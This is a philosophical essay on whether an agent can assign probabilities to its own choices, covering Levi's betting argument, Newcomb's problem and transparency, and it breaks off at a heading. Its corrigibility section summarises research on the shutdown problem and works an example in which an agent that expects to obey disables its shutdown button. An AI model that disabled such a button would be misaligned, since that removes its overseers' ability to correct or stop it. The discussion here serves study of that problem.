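# Can an Agent Coherently Predict Its Own Decisions, and What Follows for Corrigibility?

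## What does it mean for an agent to predict its own decision?

Self-prediction means forecasting one's own actions. Someone who buys a year's gym membership is guessing how often they will go, and a chess player chooses a move partly by working out what she will do after her opponent replies. Philosophers of action and decision theorists, who study rational choice formally, have long disagreed about whether an agent can forecast an action while it is still deciding whether to take it.

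The dispute also matters for the design of AI agents. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it will let people correct it or switch it off. An agent that plans several steps ahead has to make assumptions about its own later actions, including what it will do if someone asks it to stop.

### Credences, options and expected utility

A credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim. The modern notion goes back to Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 took the strength of a belief to be the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, rather than the intensity of some feeling. As Liu and Price recount in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), he thought bets were a fundamentally sound way to measure it. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) shows how the measurement works. Suppose a bet pays 200 if some claim is true, and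 90 is both the most an agent would pay for the bet and the least she would sell it for. Her betting rate is 90/200, or 0.45, and if betting rates reveal credences, her credence in the claim is also 0.45. Some of the arguments about self-prediction depend on whether betting rates always reveal credences.

An agent's options are the actions it is choosing among and believes are open to it. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) adds that the agent must be sure it would carry out the action if it chose to. An agent can therefore have the option of buying a lottery ticket but not of winning the lottery.

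An option-credence is the credence an agent has, while deciding, that it will take a given option. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek gives the example of a diner choosing between red and white wine. If she is undecided but leans towards red, and so gives red a probability of 2/3 and white 1/3, those numbers are her option-credences. They need not amount to a prediction in the everyday sense. As Hájek notes, someone who gives each of a million lottery tickets a one-in-a-million chance of winning has credences about the draw but has not predicted a winner. The philosophical dispute covers all option-credences, however tentative.

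Decision theorists rank options by expected utility. To work it out, one takes each outcome an option might have, multiplies its value to the agent (its utility) by its probability if the agent takes the option, and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the case of a student wondering whether to study for an exam. With some invented numbers, say that passing is worth 100 to her, that studying costs her 10 in effort, and that studying raises her chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.8. Then:

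- studying: 0.8 × (100 − 10) + 0.2 × (0 − 10) = 70
- not studying: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40

A student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail should still study, because studying changes which outcome is likely. The calculation uses her credence that she will pass if she studies and her credence that she will pass if she doesn't, but not her credence that she *will study*. Both sides of the dispute start from this fact and draw opposite conclusions.

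### Four things one might be asking

"Can an agent predict its own choice?" combines several questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. Hájek's diner example can illustrate all of them.

The question is whether an agent can forecast a choice while it is still making it. For example, can a diner who is deciding between red and white wine assign a probability to her ordering the red?

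That morning she could have asked herself whether she would order red in the evening, and she might have answered from experience that she does so two nights in three. Few people on either side object to predicting a later choice rather than a present one. Hájek notes that his opponents allow her a credence before she starts deliberating and after she finishes. According to Rabinowicz, most of them mean their claim to cover only the choice currently before the agent. He adds that in a problem with several steps, an agent may need to predict its future choices to know what to do first. In a footnote that Liu and Price quote, Ramsey had already allowed that a person can ask about a future voluntary action, "Shall I be able to keep it up?", but only by "dissociating" the future self, which means treating it somewhat like another person.

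The friend across the table has watched the diner order for years, and she can put the red at 70% even while the diner is undecided. Whether someone else can forecast a choice is therefore another separate issue, and defenders of the restriction on self-forecasts mostly don't object to an onlooker's credences. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, distinguish the first-person, present-tense point of view from all others. By that distinction, the diner thinking in the morning about her evening order is in the same position as her friend.

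Finally, suppose the friend announces her forecast. The diner may now order white out of contrariness. Whether a forecast stays accurate once the agent hears it depends on how the agent reacts, so a forecaster who is usually right when she keeps her forecasts secret can fail completely when she announces them. Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) gives an extreme version. A machine predicts people's next actions with 99% accuracy so long as they do not see the prediction. One test subject, Bob, refuses to do anything he learns he is at least 50% likely to do, and does whatever he learns is less likely than that. If Bob sees the machine's output and keeps to his policy, no output can be right. Askell remarks that Bob could also be his own prediction machine, in which case the same problem arises for self-prediction.

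The crowding-out thesis, named after Levi's slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction, holds that an agent deciding what to do cannot properly hold credences about which of its options it will take. It therefore concerns only the forecast that the diner might make with the waiter beside her. "Properly" is deliberately loose because defenders of the thesis disagree about what goes wrong. Some versions say that the agent cannot have such credences at all, or cannot have them rationally. Levi says that an agent should not use them to set the value of its options, though he denies that they are incoherent in themselves. He also separates a weak thesis, which rules out being certain which option one will take, from a strong one, which rules out assigning any probability to taking it.

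Wolfgang Spohn proposed the thesis in 1977, and he and Levi remain its best-known defenders. Hájek also lists Gilboa, Price and Louise as defenders. The chief critics are Rabinowicz, James Joyce and Hájek. Some more recent work is harder to classify. Liu and Price defend a qualified form of the thesis, but think much of the dispute arises because people use "credence" to mean different things. Vavova holds in *Deliberation and prediction* (2016) that deciding complicates prediction without ruling it out.

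*Prediction and Decision* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, starts from the observation that deciding, like predicting, leaves a person with a view of their own future. A decision-maker bases that view on reasons for acting, while a predictor bases it on evidence of what is likely. For example, a diner who wants to know what she will drink can look at her past orders, or she can look at the menu and decide. This difference is probably the simplest way to see why some people find it odd for an agent to predict its own decision.

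### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

Much of the literature on prediction and choice uses a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent knows all this except what the forecast was.

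| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the option it would most like to learn it had chosen. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) calculates the value of each option for a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, so its value is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so its value is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. Taking one box has the higher value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

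Under causal decision theory, one should choose the option with the best expected effects, and the choice has no effect on what is already in the boxes. Call the agent's credence that the million is there *q*. One box is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and both boxes are worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. So under the causal rule, one should always take both. In the student's exam, the two rules lead to the same choice, because studying is a sign of passing and also helps to cause it. They can lead to different choices when an act is a sign of something good but does nothing to cause it. Neal notes that 57 years of debate have brought no consensus on which rule is right. Neal sides with the causal rule and also argues that the puzzle doesn't require magic, because a predictor that merely exploited statistical differences between groups of people could be accurate enough to make the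 rules conflict. Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy, however, would require simulating the chooser's thoughts. That is fantasy for a human chooser but less so for an AI agent, since anyone with a copy of the software can run it on the same inputs and see what it does.

### Where corrigibility comes in

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. In plain words, they asked at least four things of such an agent:

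- It puts up with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
- It keeps their power to correct it intact as it changes, and builds new agents only if those are corrigible too.

To make the problem tractable, they then narrowed it to a single shutdown button. The agent's goals should lead it to shut down when someone presses the button, give it no reason to prevent or cause the press, and lead it to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary task. They knew of no design that met all five requirements. Nayebi (2026) restates the list as a definition of corrigibility. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*,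 would drop the requirement that the agent have no reason to cause shutdown, arguing that an agent about to do something catastrophic might do well to encourage it.

In the model that Soares and colleagues use, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. To value its first action, the agent must predict what it would do at the last step in each case. Thorstad describes the same assumption in later work on shutdown by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, where the agent predicts what it would choose next and plans on that basis. This is usually called backward induction.

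An agent's prediction of whether it would obey a shutdown button can affect whether it disables the button. In a made-up example, finishing a job is worth 10 to an agent, and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button before the job is done. The agent can disable the button first, but this lowers the value of the outcome by 1. Suppose the agent expects that it would comply, and that being shut down is worth 4 to it. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. A second agent expects to ignore the button and finish the job regardless. Leaving the button alone is worth 10 to that agent, and disabling it is still worth 9, so it leaves the button alone. Only the agent that expects to obey has a reason to disable the button. This result depends on the numbers, because if shutdown were worth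 10 to the obedient agent, it would have no reason to disable the button either. Both Soares and colleagues and Thornley have proved theorems about when agents of this kind interfere with the button.

The forecast in this example is about a later choice, so the crowding-out thesis, as most of its defenders intend it, does not rule it out. Once somebody presses the button, the agent is deciding whether to comply. If the thesis is right, an agent that put its own compliance at 95% while planning would now have to set that figure aside. Its overseer, the person or system entitled to correct it or shut it down, can still predict what the agent will do. If the overseer shares that prediction with the agent, the agent may respond to it, as Bob does.

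## Is it irrational to put a probability on what one is deciding?

Spohn and Levi argue for the crowding-out thesis in two main ways, one based on what an agent would pay for a bet on its own choice and the other on what use an agent could make of an option-credence.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Levi's weak thesis is that an agent choosing among options must regard each one as a serious possibility, meaning that taking it is consistent with everything the agent is certain of. By this standard, a diner who is already certain she won't order white wine is not choosing between red and white.

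Rabinowicz had put the weak thesis in terms of probability, saying that the agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1. Levi objects that an event with probability 0 can still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but it is still possible that it won't. Similarly, an agent with infinitely many equally likely options would give each of them probability 0 without ruling any of them out. Levi's wording of the thesis, unlike Rabinowicz's, allows for this. The difference hardly matters when there are only a few options, as in a choice between two wines.

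The strong thesis, which gives no option a probability, still allows the diner to be certain that she will order exactly one wine from the list. But she may not assign a probability to any narrower claim, such as that she will order a red. She may not even give it a vague range such as "between 0.5 and 0.8". Rabinowicz points out that the ban covers only unconditional probabilities, so she may still have a credence that she will order red *if* the waiter recommends it. He and Levi agree about what the strong thesis means but disagree about whether it is true.

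### Levi's betting argument

Levi published his argument in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997) and restated it in 2007. It can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose red is worth 10 to the diner and white is worth 6. Someone offers her a bet that pays 5, in the same units, if she orders red. She has to settle on the wine and the bet together, so she now has four options, and their values depend on the price of the bet:

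| | Bet costs 3 | Bet costs 5 | Bet costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order red and take the bet | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Order red and refuse the bet | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Order white and take the bet | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Order white and refuse the bet | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the bet costs less than 5, her best plan is to take it and order red. At 5 she loses nothing by doing so, and above 5 she should refuse the bet. The most she would pay is therefore the whole prize of 5, so her betting rate for red is 5/5, or 1. The rate would still be 1 if white were worth 9.9.

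Levi then reasons as follows:

1. If betting rates reveal credences, the diner's credence that she will order red is 1. Since she would pay the full prize and not a fraction less, Levi takes this to be absolute certainty.
2. Ordering white is therefore not a serious possibility for her.
3. By the weak thesis, white is not one of her options.
4. The same goes for any choice in which some options are worse than others. The agent's only options are the best ones, so a rule of rational choice, which is supposed to exclude the bad options, never has anything to exclude.

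Levi calls this result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", and he avoids it by denying that the diner has a credence about her order. He adds that someone could accept the result without contradicting themselves. His argument therefore depends on the weak thesis, the equation of credences with betting rates, and the requirement that rules of choice sometimes exclude something. His critics have mostly challenged the first two assumptions.

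Rabinowicz noticed that the method gives strange results when two options are tied. Suppose both wines are worth 10, and the diner may buy a bet on red or a bet on white, but not both. Each bet pays 5 if she orders that wine. She could pay 5 for the bet on red, order red and end up with 10, the same as she would get without a bet. The same is true of white. Her betting rate is then 1 for each wine, although she can't be certain of ordering both. Levi replied that no rational agent would pay full price for both bets, and that the diner should be certain only that she will order one wine or the other. That is true, but Rabinowicz allows her only one bet. The rate of 1 for each tied wine suggests that the method wasn't measuring belief when it gave a rate of 1 for a preferred wine either.

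### Bets taken "on their own"

Rabinowicz's main objection is that Levi showed the diner is willing to take the bet *and* order red, which doesn't imply that she is willing to take the bet considered on its own. Suppose she is only 90% sure that she would order red after taking it. At a price of 5 she can gain nothing and has a 10% chance of losing 5, so she should refuse. The most she should pay is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which gives a betting rate of 0.9. Rabinowicz compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but who shouldn't accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve.

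Levi replied in 2007 that these doubts don't apply to the case he described. "Take the bet and order red" is one of the diner's options, so by his definition of an option she is sure that she would carry it out if she chose it. If instead she can only accept or refuse the bet and has no control over the wine, she isn't deliberating about the wine, and Levi allows her to have a credence about it.

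I think Levi is right that a diner who chooses the wine and the bet together has no separate price for the bet. But this makes it harder to read her price as a degree of belief, and Levi himself says that a betting rate found this way doesn't reveal one. The reason, as Liu and Price explain, is that a bet on one's own act adds a sum of money to that act, so the agent's response to the bet shows what she prefers rather than what she expects.

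Spohn observed in 1977 that an agent's willingness to bet on its own act depends on the net gain and not on the odds. The diner who values red at 10 and white at 6 will switch to white if a bet on white gains her more than 4. In Rabinowicz's illustration, she accepts a bet that costs 10 and pays 15, for a gain of 5, and orders white. She refuses one that costs 4 and pays 6, for a gain of only 2, though the price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases. Because she values red 4 more than white, the most she would pay for a bet on white is always 4 less than the prize, which is 20% of a prize of 5 and 99.6% of a prize of 1,000. Those percentages can't all be her credence that she will order white.

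Spohn concluded that an agent has no credence about the act she is deciding on. Rabinowicz replied that the argument wrongly assumes the agent is certain of her own rationality, and that once this is repaired, it also counts against credences about future acts. For example, if someone bets today that she will go running tomorrow, the bet gives her a reason to run. Levi allows credences about later choices, and Spohn, who had seemed open to banning them in 1978, allowed them in later work. One could defend credences about later acts by imagining a bet that the agent forgets as soon as she takes it, so that it can't affect what she does tomorrow. This defence doesn't work for a present choice, because she settles the bet and the act at the same moment and has no time to forget.

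Rabinowicz therefore concedes that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for its current options, and concludes that credences need not match betting rates. Hájek draws the same conclusion from an example that involves no deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would expect to still be awake at 5 a.m. Offering the bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure. *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann 2023) compares this to a physical measurement that disturbs what it measures.

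Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would, at least in principle, avoid the disturbance. The diner agrees to trade a bet on red at a fixed price without any idea whether she will buy or sell it, so the bet gives her no extra reason to order red. Suppose her credence in red is 0.6 and the prize is 100. At a price of 60, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0. At 70, buying has an expected value of −10 and selling +10. If she judges each price by the worse of the two values, she will accept only at 60, which reveals her credence. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant of which side they will be on. He also notes that under other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's own, she should refuse even at 60. The example still shows that an option-credence can have some connection with betting, even if the connection is of no practical use to a bookmaker.

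### Does a rational agent already know what it will do?

The worry about rules with nothing to exclude doesn't depend on bets, and Herrmann considers it the strongest argument against option-credences. In 1979 Frederic Schick gave a version that uses only the agent's knowledge of itself. Suppose an agent knows which options it will face and how it will rank them, believes it will choose the best one and carry it out, and won't change its mind about any of this beforehand. If one option is best, these beliefs together imply that the agent will take it. Once the agent draws that conclusion, it has nothing left to decide. Schick adds that the agent needn't believe it will choose rationally, because any theory of how it will choose that picks out one option causes the same problem.

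Hájek replies that a rational diner needn't be certain that she will choose rationally, and given the usual evidence about people she probably shouldn't be. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that she will choose badly when the waiter arrives, she can give red 0.95 and white 0.05. Both are then serious possibilities, so the rules of choice still serve to exclude white. Even if she were certain of choosing the best wine, she might not yet have worked out which it was. Levi could say that an ideally rational agent would see the answer at once, but Hájek points out that such an agent doesn't deliberate at all, so the thesis would become that rationality crowds out deliberation.

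Hájek also argues that rules of choice can be useful even when they exclude none of the options. If the two wines are equally good, the diner still has a real choice, and she might settle it by tossing a coin. If she knows the coin is fair, her credence that she will choose a given wine should be one half.

Joyce replies, in a 2002 paper that Herrmann discusses, that an agent may well be certain of its act once it has finished deliberating, but that this doesn't settle what credences it has while deliberating. Joyce also rejects the weak thesis. He thinks an agent can be certain that it won't take an option and still have that option available, because it could change its mind, and doing so would give it new evidence about what it was going to do. Herrmann sides with Levi here. He argues that if an agent is certain it won't change its mind, crediting it with the power to do so adds something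 to its picture of the world that it expects never to make a difference. Herrmann nevertheless accepts option-credences and gives his own account of how they fit with control.

Whether or not the weak thesis is true, the argument from self-knowledge concerns only certainty, so it gives an agent no reason to drop a credence of 0.95. To get from "don't be certain" to "have no credence at all", Levi needs the claim that any credence the diner has must equal her betting rate, because only her betting rate turns out to be 1. The betting examples undermine that claim.

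### Are option-credences any use?

Spohn's other argument is simpler. Rabinowicz reports that Spohn thought it explained why the strong thesis was so intuitively plausible. To choose, an agent needs to know what would result from each act and how much it would like those results. It then takes the act it likes most, "be its probability as it may". Since the act's probability plays no part in the choice, Spohn sees no sense in attributing such a probability to the agent.

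Some versions of decision theory do mention the probability of an act, but it makes no difference to the result. In Richard Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory, the probability of an outcome *O* given an act *A* is a ratio:

P(*O* given *A*) = P(*O* and *A*) / P(*A*)

The expected utility of the act is therefore

U(*A*) = [sum over outcomes of P(*O* and *A*) × utility of (*O* and *A*)] / P(*A*)

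An agent can work this out without knowing P(*A*). Each P(*O* and *A*) in the sum equals P(*A*) × P(*O* given *A*), so P(*A*) is a factor of every term in the numerator and cancels with the P(*A*) in the denominator.

In the exam example, if the student studies, she has a 0.8 chance of passing, as before, and passing is worth 90 while failing is worth −10.

| Her credence that she will study | Studies and passes | Studies and fails | Expected utility of studying |
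|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | (0.40 × 90 − 0.10 × 10) / 0.5 = 70 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | (0.08 × 90 − 0.02 × 10) / 0.1 = 70 |

She gets 70 whether she thinks she will probably study or probably won't. The formula is undefined only when her credence is 0, because it then divides by zero.

Joyce defends option-credences but agrees that they should make no difference here. In passages from his 2002 paper that Liu and Price quote, he says that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always fallacious. He thinks an agent can avoid the fallacy by keeping an act's probability out of the act's expected utility, without giving up the probability itself. There is an exception when an act is evidence about what its own effects would be. Joyce argues in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) that information about what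 one is likely to do can then change which option looks best.

For ordinary choices, then, both sides accept that option-credences don't help determine an option's value. Hájek argues that this doesn't make it irrational to have them, using a parallel from Edward Elliott. Standard decision theory makes no use of how much an agent would like events beyond its control, such as tomorrow's weather, but people plainly have preferences about the weather. Hájek adds that credences are mainly for recording uncertainty, and a diner who hasn't made up her mind is uncertain what she will order.

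Rabinowicz thinks option-credences could also save effort, because an agent can spend less time on an option that it finds unattractive and thinks it is very unlikely to choose. Spohn replied that this concerns the process of deliberating, which decision theory was never meant to describe. That seems a fair reason to leave option-credences out of a decision model, but it does not justify the person being modelled in giving them up.

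### The trouble with gaps

If the strong thesis is true, a deliberating agent has no credences about which option it will choose. Hájek argues that these gaps conflict with two standard principles about how credences should change over time.

The first is conditionalization. When an agent learns some evidence, its new credence in any claim should equal its old credence in that claim given the evidence. Suppose that in the morning the diner gives red a probability of 2/3. According to the strong thesis, this number disappears when she starts deliberating at 7 p.m., and a new one appears once she has decided. But starting to deliberate didn't teach her anything that would undermine the 2/3. Rabinowicz makes the same complaint, noting that she still has the evidence of her past orders and may well remember how she arrived at the figure. He suggests that a defender could divide the mind into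 parts, so that the part that chooses has no access to a credence that another part still holds, but he asks why the mind would need to hide the number if it does no harm.

The second principle is Reflection, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. It requires an agent's current credence to equal the average of the credences it might have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. If the diner thinks her 7 p.m. credence in red is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, her credence this morning should be 0.7. If she expects to have no credence at 7 p.m., there is nothing to average, so her morning credence violates the principle even though Levi allows it.

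The gaps also spread to other claims. Hájek imagines deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq when he knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he had a credence that she will worry, he would have the same credence that he will go to Iraq, so the thesis takes away both. A looser connection has the same effect. Rabinowicz gives a formula for any event *E* that is more or less likely depending on whether the agent does *A*:

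P(*A*) = [P(*E*) − P(*E* given not-*A*)] / [P(*E* given *A*) − P(*E* given not-*A*)]

The student thinks she has a 0.8 chance of passing if she studies and 0.4 if she doesn't. If she also has a credence of 0.6 that she will pass, her credence that she will study must be (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5. The strong thesis rules out any credence that she will study while she is deciding, so it also rules out any credence that she will pass. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn and Levi both accept that the thesis extends to events of this kind. Their position is consistent, and she doesn't need an overall probability of passing to choose well. But it is a lot to give up merely because she is deciding whether to study.

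Levi uses the spreading to dismiss Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent believes that the predictor has a 90% chance of being right whichever option the agent takes, and also that the agent has a 90% chance of choosing as predicted whichever prediction was made. Call the probability that the agent takes one box *x* and the probability that the predictor expected one box *y*. Then *x* = 0.9*y* + 0.1(1 − *y*) and *y* = 0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*), and the only solution is *x* = *y* = 0.5. The agent is committed to an option-credence of one half, so Levi says that this isn't a proper decision problem. However, evidential decision theory needs only the first belief to compare the options, and that belief alone doesn't fix an option-credence. As Rabinowicz argues, an agent could know how likely each prediction is given each choice and have no credence about the choice itself. Levi's argument therefore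 applies only to some versions of the problem.

Hájek's remaining objection compares the agent with other people who predict her choice. The diner's friend may think there is a 70% chance that she will order the red. The diner knows everything her friend knows about her past orders, and may also notice a slight leaning towards red that nobody else can detect. It would be odd if the person with more evidence were the one who couldn't have a credence. Hájek also describes someone who studies an anonymous agent's options, tastes and habits, forms credences about what the agent will choose, and then discovers that she is the agent. The strong thesis requires her to lose those credences at that moment, although she has learned only that they were about her. Liu and Price reply that something similar happens with beliefs generally when people consider them from the first-person, present-tense point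 of view.

### What Levi concedes

In his 2007 paper, Levi complains that Rabinowicz misread him and Spohn as calling option-credences incoherent. He says a deliberating agent could have them, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", a by-product with no influence on the choice. He objects instead to using one number both as a credence about an option and as a betting rate for calculating expected values.

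This brings Levi close to Joyce, who calls the probabilities of acts "a kind of epiphenomena in decision theory". But Levi doesn't think an agent needs these probabilities. Joyce thinks that an agent's credences about what it will decide help to cause its action, and that an agent who has those credences and knows its decisions are effective must also have credences about its acts. Hájek discusses a similar suggestion by Price, that option-credences exist but are "muted". He replies that a muted credence is still a credence and counts the suggestion as a retreat from the thesis, which is also how Levi's concession looks.

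Liu and Price show that much of the remaining disagreement depends on the meaning of "credence". They imagine an agent with a digital assistant that estimates the probability of each of the agent's possible acts from past purchases and restaurant bookings. The agent has option-credences even while deliberating if the assistant's estimates count as part of the agent's mind, but not if credences must by definition show up in choices among bets. Levi similarly holds that the purpose of probabilities is to determine expected values, and he has no use for option-credences because they can't serve that purpose.

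The thesis is right about how option-credences should be used. The diner shouldn't treat her probably ordering red as a reason to order it, and she can't find out how likely she is to order it by asking what she would pay for a bet. Levi may also be right that if she were already certain what she would order, she would have nothing left to decide. But none of this makes it irrational for her to think, while she is still deciding, that she will probably order red.

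## Does deciding rule out viewing oneself as an observer would?

Another argument for the crowding-out thesis doesn't rely on bets. It starts from how people answer questions about their own minds. If someone asks the diner whether her friend believes the restaurant is about to close, she will think about what her friend has said and done. If someone asks whether she believes it herself, she will think about the empty tables and the sign in the window, not about her own behaviour.

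### Transparency

The philosopher Roy Edgley called this feature of thinking transparency, because a person looks through the question about her belief to what the belief is about. Liu and Price quote him as saying that he could not distinguish the question "Do I think that P?" from the question of whether P is the case, since in answering one he also answers the other. The two questions can still have different correct answers, because people have false beliefs. Transparency covers only present thinking. To find out what she believed yesterday, the diner has to consult her memory, which is a kind of evidence.

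Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), explained transparency by separating two inquiries. A theoretical inquiry into one's own mind ends in a true description of it, and a deliberative inquiry ends in forming or endorsing an attitude. When the diner asks herself what she believes, she sets the theoretical question aside and asks "What am I to believe?", which she answers by working out what is true. Moran thought the same was true of action. She replaces "What am I going to do now?" with "What am I to do?" and answers that by looking at the wine list. Once she settles on red, she knows that she will order it and can tell her friend so, and she has gained this ordinary knowledge about a particular person by deciding.

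Transparency also helps explain a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The oddity disappears in the past tense or when the sentence is about someone else, as in "It is raining, but she doesn't believe that it is." When a speaker concludes that it is raining, the same consideration settles what she believes. Several philosophers have found a similar oddity in "I'm 70% sure I'll order the red, and I'm making up my mind as we speak."

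Liu and Price take transparency to be the sound core of the crowding-out thesis. They say that while the diner is deciding, the deliberative route to knowing what she will order crowds out the theoretical one. This claim is narrower than Levi's, since it allows her a credence that reflects how far her deliberation has got, such as a leaning towards red because she is having lamb. But she can't, while deciding, form a credence from evidence about herself, such as her having ordered red two nights in three.

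On this account there is also a reason for Joyce's rule that one should never argue "I am likely to do this, so I should". Liu and Price point out that the rule needs one, because a person might quite like to prove her own forecast right. Their explanation is that during deliberation her credence about the act comes from her reasons for it, so she can't also use the credence as one of those reasons. (She can order the red because she remembers predicting it and wants to have been right, but then her reason is that she made the prediction.)

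Joyce says that a deliberating agent who thinks she is free *need not* fit her beliefs about her act to her earlier evidence, because beliefs about one's own decisions make themselves true. Liu and Price reply with a coin that has "The result is heads" written on one side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up will be true, but people can still have evidence beforehand about how the coin will land. Liu and Price also think Joyce's "need not" is too weak, because the agent has stopped asking the question that the evidence bears on and so can no longer choose to use it.

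Moran's argument probably doesn't show that deciding rules out viewing oneself as an observer would. He reasons that a person who treated all her thoughts as data about herself would have no beliefs left for the data to be about. That shows she can't *only* observe herself, but it leaves open whether she can observe herself while deciding. Moran himself describes only how people "ordinarily" treat such questions, and he allows that someone may have "a purely predictive basis" for knowing what he will do.

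### Credences in suspension

Hájek objected that the thesis leaves gaps in an agent's credences. Liu and Price answer that such gaps are common and harmless. A satnav shows no new route while it recalculates after a wrong turn, and an old-fashioned airport board shows no arrival time while its flaps are turning. Their main example is Agatha Christie's detective Miss Marple. Before lunch she is 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she discovers new evidence, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. A constable who reported then that she was 75% confident would mislead people, though he couldn't give a better figure. If she thinks a guilty butler would probably kill again, her credence that there will be another murder is suspended too.

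Her credence thus disappears, along with others, and then comes back. Hájek objected to exactly this in the diner's case. Any agent that needs time to update will have such gaps, and Liu and Price conclude that rules such as conditionalization and Reflection can't apply literally to real agents.

The comparison is imperfect, as they admit. Unlike Marple, who learned something at lunch, the diner learned nothing by opening the wine list, so they must appeal to transparency to explain why the diner's credence should lapse. They also admit that one could describe Marple as keeping her 75% but marking it as under review. That may even be the better description, since she would surely give the inspector some figure if he had to decide at once whether to post a guard outside the butler's door.

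Two imaginary creatures show how a gap can depend on the way an agent is built. Both turn left or right at random. Partial Dice Head tosses an internal coin and keeps thinking while the coin is in the air. If it knows the coin is fair, it gives each direction a probability of 50%, and it can adjust the figure if it detects a bias. Total Dice Head has no coin, so it unplugs its whole central processor and tosses that, and a smaller module then plugs the processor back in. While the processor is unplugged, Total Dice Head can't weigh evidence about anything, including which way it will turn.

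People would resemble Total Dice Head if choosing took up all the attention that self-prediction needs. The crowding-out thesis would then be true of people, but only as a fact about human psychology. Liu and Price offer this as a hypothesis and think there is also a deeper reason, which they illustrate with a story about breakfast.

### Ordering toast

The owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest every morning whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. If he says yes to the first question, he has ordered toast, and she can charge him for it even if he doesn't eat it. His answer to the second is only a forecast, and his forecasts keep turning out wrong. After a week she loses patience and asks sarcastically whether he will have toast today, and whether he *expects* to order toast today.

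Liu and Price consider three practical explanations of what is odd about her last question. The guest may be unable to think about both things at once, there may be nothing left to forecast once he has ordered, or his expectation may shift too much while he is deciding to be worth reporting. They prefer a stronger explanation, drawn from Moran. Once she has asked the guest to decide, asking what he expects to order merely repeats the request.

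But even at breakfast, the guest can sometimes say what he expects to order before he has decided. Suppose the owner has to put the bread in now, and the guest needs another minute. The guest might say, "I haven't decided, but I usually do, so you'd better put some in." That is a sensible answer to the question about what he expects, and it isn't an order. The owner's question normally sounds silly because an order makes a forecast unnecessary, which is the second of the practical explanations. Liu and Price could reply that the guest stopped deciding for a moment to look at himself as the owner does. But then the gap need last only while he is weighing the reasons, and he can consult a forecast whenever he pauses.

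### The phone in the guest's pocket

The guest might also carry a phone with a digital assistant, like the one described earlier, that predicts his orders while he is still deciding. Liu and Price suggest that Moran wouldn't count the assistant as part of the guest, because it doesn't share responsibility for what he decides, not because it is outside his head.

Suppose a tennis player challenges a line call, and while everyone waits for the electronic review, someone asks a phone to predict the verdict. However accurate the phone was, it wouldn't be part of the umpiring system, because the review would overrule it whenever the two disagreed. By contrast, the manufacturer of an airport arrivals board could add a screen that showed the latest time while the flaps turned, and people could reasonably call the combination an arrivals board. Whether "the board" then had a gap would be an uninteresting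 question about words.

Liu and Price think the dispute over the crowding-out thesis depends on the meaning of "agent" as well as "credence". They think the thesis holds if an agent is whatever takes responsibility for its decisions and a credence is a state that guides the agent. It fails if "agent" covers a person together with their phone, or if "credence" covers a stored record of what the person thought before they began to deliberate. They suggest the debate has been so hard to settle because nothing important depends on it. They consider it important that deciding is a distinctive way of coming to know what one will do.

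That seems right, but it also limits the thesis's use as a guide to action. If the guest's phone predicts a 90% chance that he will choose toast, defining the agent to exclude the phone gives him no reason to distrust that figure.

### Two marathons

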